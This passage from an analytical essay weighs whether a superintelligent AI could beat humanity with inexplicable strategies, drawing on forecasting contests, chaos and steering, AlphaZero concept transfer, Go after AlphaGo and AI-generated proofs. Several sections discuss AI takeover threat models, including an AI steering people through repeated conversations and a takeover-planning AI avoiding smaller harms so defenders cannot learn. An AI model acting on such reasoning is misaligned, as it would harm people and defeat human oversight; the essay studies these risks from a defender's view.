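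There are two serious objections to reading much into this. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in 2024, so the institute is using statistical extrapolation to compare new machines with an old human score. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.) The second objection concerns the market questions, where forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters, both human and machine. Of those with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, which may mean only that they stayed near the price.

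The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem by having ten professional forecasters compete against AI systems on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's scores, where zero would mean a tie.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
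| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten professionals each still beat every AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

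The prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. The last two scores in the table could mean that both are approaching the same ceiling, or that AI is improving rapidly and happens to be drawing level, and two seasons are too few to tell which.

Other evidence suggests that respected forecasters often have room to improve. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters had a better average Brier score on 16 races (0.086) than the prediction market Polymarket (0.101), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Polymarket's prices had therefore probably not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, although about 40% of the difference came from Iowa alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated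 it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Their extra error was clearly reducible, since the experts avoided it with much the same information.

Politics may be closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's well-known predictions for the years up to 2026. Most of the technical ones were right, but the political and cultural ones mostly failed.

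Even if the ceiling on accuracy is low, a small advantage can add up. Suppose a market puts each of a series of events at 50%, and a better forecaster knows the true chance is 60%. The forecaster's Brier score would be only 0.01 better than the market's on average. But if they bet a fifth of their current money on each event at even odds, they would typically be a thousand times richer after about 340 bets, provided the market was large enough to keep accepting their bets.

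A planner also needs to forecast how one event would change the chance of another, which these contests rarely test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but lists these conditional questions as an open problem. An AI considering an attack would have to answer such questions about its own actions, with few past cases to learn from.

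### How much a falling apple can show

Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much a sufficiently intelligent mind could learn from little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, a civilisation of extremely intelligent humans receives a slow series of pictures from outside its universe. They work out the physics of the outside world and eventually outwit the beings there, who think far more slowly. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame.

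titotal, the physicist who investigated nanotechnology, answered in 2023 by calculating what such frames could reveal, and concluded that they do not contain enough information to single out general relativity. The difficulty is easy to see with a few numbers. Suppose an apple falls one metre and each pixel of the picture covers a millimetre. Gravity is very slightly stronger near the ground, which shifts the apple by about 50 nanometres compared with a fall at constant acceleration. That is a twenty-thousandth of a pixel. The effects of relativity are smaller still, at less than a nanometre. The frames fit the rule "things speed up steadily as they fall" as well as they fit Newton's or Einstein's theory.

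Bayes' rule explains why greater intelligence would not help to choose between them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data under theory A / chance of the data under theory B)

If two theories make the data equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A webcam frame can contain millions of bits, but the bits describing an apple's colour do not favour Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's.

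Yudkowsky's original claim is less vulnerable to this objection than the popular versions are. He wrote only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, and he allowed that it might still think Newton's theory more likely. A mind that generated theories in order of simplicity could list relativity without any evidence for it. But listing a theory is of little practical use until there is evidence favouring it over the others, and the superintelligence would need better data for that.

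A real AI would start with far more than three frames, since it could read most of what people have written and measured. Existing knowledge is sometimes enough, as with the processor flaws, and sometimes not, as with the failed attempts to build with diamond.

### Acting without a good forecast

Hoel asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it cannot predict next week's weather. One of his readers replied that you don't need to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather. The Allied commanders could not forecast the weather for D-Day when they planned the 1944 invasion. They prepared for several dates, waited for a short-range forecast, and postponed the landing by a day.

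Professional pinball players do something similar. Heninger observes that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. He takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* drew the opposite conclusion, that control usually means avoiding such situations. Both are right about pinball, but the commenter's point matters more in a conflict, because chaos gives the defender some benefit only if the attacker can't avoid it, and an attacker can often choose a plan that does.

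An attacker can also steer a chaotic system, keeping it on course by making small corrections faster than the errors grow. AI Impacts notes that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable. In Heninger's game, predicting 12 bounces requires knowing the ball's position to within the width of an atom. A player who could nudge the ball before every bounce would only have to place it to within about 4 millimetres, because the error grows only fivefold before the next correction.

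Unlike forecasting, steering requires the attacker to keep watching the system and acting on it, which gives defenders repeated chances to notice and a specific channel to cut off. A machine that thinks much faster than people could easily calculate the corrections, but it would still need a way to deliver them. Heninger and Johnson expect chaos in the brain to make precise, long-term control of a person harder. This seems plausible for an AI that gets one short conversation, but it is less reassuring if the AI talks to the same person every day.

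Noah Smith replies that some of what looks like noise may follow patterns too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. He calls these patterns "cloud laws" and argues that a machine could still use them. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of how people communicate, with little success. Language models then learned to write like people, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith suspects that other subjects are also too complicated for simple laws but not hopelessly chaotic, and he suggests economics, politics and turbulent air as candidates. If he is right, machines could reduce some of the prediction error that experts now consider irreducible.

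Language is at least one such case, but an unusually favourable one, because people had already written trillions of words for the models to learn from. There have been far fewer wars, coups and financial crises, and each happened under different conditions, so a machine might never have enough examples to learn their cloud laws, if they have any. Persuasion is a more worrying candidate, because an AI that talks to millions of people can collect new examples every day. A strategy based on such a regularity would be magic in a stronger sense than the air conditioner, whose principle can be explained in a few lessons.

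## Whether people can understand a winning strategy once they see it

The 10th-century householder could have learned how an air conditioner works. A more extreme version of the magic argument concerns inexplicable strategies, which people could not understand however well someone explained them. If a superintelligence had many such strategies, people could not learn from their defeats even if they survived.

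### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can. He compares minds to computers. A pocket calculator can do only a few things, but a slightly more complicated machine can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Beyond that threshold, computers differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not. On his view, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more than we do, but we could eventually understand any of its ideas, including a winning strategy.

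If there is a threshold, the first species to cross it would also be the first to write books about it. Its position just below our own species is therefore not a very strong reason to doubt that it exists.

The step from computation to understanding is weaker. A person with enough paper can carry out any program by hand. For a language model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every word, each word would take about two trillion multiplications and additions, or about 63,000 years at one operation a second. Someone with unlimited time could do this knowing only how to add and multiply, and would finish with no idea why the model produced that word. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese.

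Deutsch could reply that understanding is also a kind of program, so a brain that can run any program can run that one. But people cannot load a program into their heads, and they can hold only a few things in mind at once. Someone might check all 10,000 steps in a plan and never see why the plan works. Better brains or tools might eventually solve this, but a defender can use only what is available at the time.

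The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in a 1989 article. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it, as a monkey's mind is closed to electrons. His main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. We know our own consciousness through introspection and the brain through observation, and neither shows us both. McGinn concludes that the link is natural but that humans will never grasp it.

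Even if he is right, a defender may not need that kind of understanding, because knowing which step to prevent is often enough to stop an attack. Anaesthetists switch off consciousness every day without knowing how the brain produces it, and sailors prevented scurvy with citrus fruit long before anyone knew about vitamin C.

### Wolpert's paramecium

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) points out that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot even conceive of a question, let alone answer one about physics. He asks whether there are other tools of thought, as basic as the question, that humans can never imagine.

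One of his reasons for suspecting so is that brains use a great deal of energy, so evolution should have given us little more intelligence than our ancestors needed to survive. Another is statistical. As far as we can tell, every other species lacks the ability to understand all of reality. Wolpert applies Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if all *n* cases so far have had some property, then:

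chance that the next case has it too = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that this calculation is crude. It would also imply that humans almost certainly cannot do algebra, since no other species can, so it is a poor guide to what humans can understand.

Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of mathematics. Every proof is a finite series of statements, each a finite string of symbols, and human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that a tool people developed largely for talking to each other should be exactly what is needed to describe the universe. He also describes an endless hierarchy of imaginary computers, each able to solve problems that none of the computers below it can solve.

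These are good reasons to doubt that people can understand everything, but much weaker reasons to think that an AI could understand things we can't, because an AI on an ordinary digital computer also works with finite strings of symbols. To move up Wolpert's hierarchy, it would need something like a device that could determine whether any given program would ever stop, which nobody knows how to build. Wolpert expects networks of AIs that make contracts with each other to behave in ways that people cannot predict even in theory, but the theorem he relies on would also apply to the AIs' own predictions.

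Wolpert accepts that his essay is a finite string of symbols and so might be missing something. He suggests that we ask our more intelligent successors, whether biological or artificial, if there are things we cannot conceive of.

### Chess wins that nobody can explain

The unexplained wins in solved chess endings come from endgame tables, which programmers build by working backwards from checkmate. The computer lists every arrangement of a few pieces and marks the checkmates. It then marks each position as won if the player to move can reach a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions.

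In chess, the longest forced win with seven pieces on the board takes 549 moves, and even a grandmaster can't see the purpose of most of them. We know the moves are right because an endgame table shows that the alternatives are worse, but nobody has found a shorter explanation.

A shorter reason might still exist, and people have learned to play some simpler endings from tables. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against the rook of a computer with a perfect table, and failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After studying the ending for a few weeks, he tried again and won on the 50th move.

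The computer found the 549-move win by listing every position, a method that quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. This limits how well the win models the way a superintelligence might beat us. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 100, and the full game has more than 10^44. There are far more possible designs for a virus or a molecular machine. No opponent can examine them all, so it needs a pattern to tell which ones are promising, and a teacher can at least try to explain a pattern. A superintelligence would therefore tend to have the most trouble finding the facts that are hardest to explain.

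One exception is when a large domain contains a small part that an attacker can search completely. For example, a stretch of five amino acids in a protein has only 3.2 million variants. The best one might work for no reason that anyone could state briefly, so defenders could test the molecule and see that it worked but might not understand why.

The other exception, which worries me more, is Noah Smith's "cloud laws", diffuse patterns that a neural network could use without listing every case, even in a very large domain. Researchers have been able to test whether people can learn from a network's judgements.

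### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports finding many human chess concepts in its neural network. This suggests that different minds arrive at some of the same ideas, at least when the rules are the same. But a search for human concepts would not reveal any other concepts the network may have.

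In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have. They compared the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected, and treated any pattern of network activity that was consistently stronger in one group as a candidate concept. They then applied two tests. The first kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

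They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
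| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 25% | 47% |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero would first send it further up the board, wait for Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, which gives the seemingly pointless detour its purpose. In one line of play, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what it achieved. The grandmaster then solved two of four new puzzles using this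 concept, compared with none of four before.

Other lessons failed. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes one about gaining space instead of winning back a lost pawn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards.

The study was small, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected concepts that another network could learn, so they may have discarded the ideas that would have been hardest to teach. We can conclude that people can learn some ideas that only a machine had, but we can't tell what share of its ideas they could learn. But the method does not produce explanations in words, so the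 grandmasters had to work everything out from a handful of examples. A good teacher might have helped them learn more.

### What changed in Go after AlphaGo

Go is better evidence because thousands of professional games are on record. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used the Go program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

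Players also became more original. For each game, the researchers found the first move that set it apart from every earlier game in their records. Before the superhuman programs, these novel moves scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards they scored only 0.09 points lower, even though the other moves had improved too.

Professionals evidently learned something more general than a list of the programs' moves. To test whether they had only memorised moves, the researchers checked several cases in which memory would not help much. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too. So had moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have diverged from all previous openings by move 21. Players also improved their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendations.

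Professional Go players needed more than watching AlphaGo win to improve, however. Studies described in *Computers and chess masters* found that the quality of professional play stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on similar methods came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at a total gain of about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly.

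AlphaGo's games against Lee had been public since March 2016. If those games had been enough to learn from, we would expect players to have improved before 2017, and those in the army to have improved too. Professionals seem to have needed a program they could try different moves against to see how it would respond. A defender who has only the records of past defeats is in a position closer to that of the players in the army.

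*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over the last 300 years of recorded games, Go players have increasingly chosen the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. The agreement rose slowly for most of that time and has risen steeply since 2017.

But learning from the programs did not make professionals their equals. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's rating at 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against it. That figure is very rough, but it shows that a stronger player can keep much of its advantage after people have understood many of its ideas.

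### Proofs that arrived before their explanations

People could check that the mathematical results of 2026 were right well before they understood them. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for instance, is a map that turns three numbers into three others, using polynomials of degree up to seven. To meet the conjecture's condition, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant must be the same everywhere, which for polynomials of this size could require 1,329 coefficients to cancel out. The three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients to adjust between them, so success looks very unlikely. Yet the determinant is −2 everywhere, and the map sends three different starting points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed.

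Anyone who can do the algebra can check this. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem, told Fortune (2026) that current AI models give you the "how" without the "why".

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came out on a Sunday in July. By Tuesday, other people had explained geometrically why it works, and the mathematician Terence Tao had written his own explanation. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) says the bare formula looks like "a massive miracle" and tries to derive it with as few miracles as possible, though a few surprising steps remain. Researchers also posted simpler proofs of the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis within days.

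In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn, also a mathematician, is less optimistic about the general situation. He writes that current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, which are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. In his view, reading a proof is not enough to understand it deeply. People also have to question it and rebuild it for themselves, so even a clear explanation of a discovery would leave them with work to do.

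Human mathematicians can be just as hard to follow. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand the proof, but Cohn allows that it may be valid. If it is, a human has already produced a strategy that other experts could not understand even after seeing all of it, and a poor explanation may be enough to make a strategy that hard to understand.

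The number of results is a separate problem. Tao told Bumiller (2026), in *Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'*, that he was "just numb" to events that would have been jaw-dropping a year earlier. Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI* reports his concern that proofs are arriving faster than researchers can examine, explain and use them. If 50 groups of specialists each needed two weeks to understand one result, they would need about 15 weeks for the 372 problems that OpenAI's October release covered. The backlog would grow if another release of that size arrived every month. The famous results attracted many experts at once, so how quickly people understood them is a poor guide to how quickly they will understand the rest.

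One proposed response is a journal that would put understanding a result above being first to prove it and also require a computer-checked proof. This would help mathematicians, who can safely leave a correct theorem unexplained for a few years.

### What later understanding is worth to a defender

A defender often can't wait to see a strategy before learning to block it. Suppose an opponent has five strategies that the defender can't foresee but can block after losing to each one once. If they meet 100 times and the opponent uses a new strategy whenever it has one, the defender loses the first five contests and wins the other 95. If any defeat is fatal, the defender doesn't survive the first contest, so being able to learn doesn't help. If the opponent invents a new strategy before every contest, the defender loses all 100, even though they understand each defeat afterwards.

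Most of the encouraging evidence comes from situations in which people who fail can try again. Go professionals can lose to a program and play again the next day, and a mathematician who misunderstands a proof can reread it. The armies that adapted to new weapons also survived long enough to do so. The takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would leave nobody able to use the lesson. An AI that first caused smaller harms, such as fraud or break-ins, would give people a chance to learn, but a capable AI that was planning a takeover would have a reason to avoid causing them.

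The students in these studies also had a lot of help. The grandmasters received complete solutions to carefully chosen puzzles, and the mathematicians received complete proofs in notation they already used. Someone recovering from an attack might have only the damage to study, with no record of the steps that caused it, and the attacker could leave false clues.

Defenders can improve their chances by taking some of their losses early, in simulations where losing does no harm. A company that holds a model's weights can set the model against human teams in simulated attacks, study how it won, and repeat the exercise. It could also search the network for unfamiliar concepts, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. However, this only prepares defenders for the model the company has, and a later model may have strategies that the earlier one lacked. The company would have to learn from each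 model before somebody built a much stronger one, and the professionals who studied Go programs needed more than a year to learn as much as they did.
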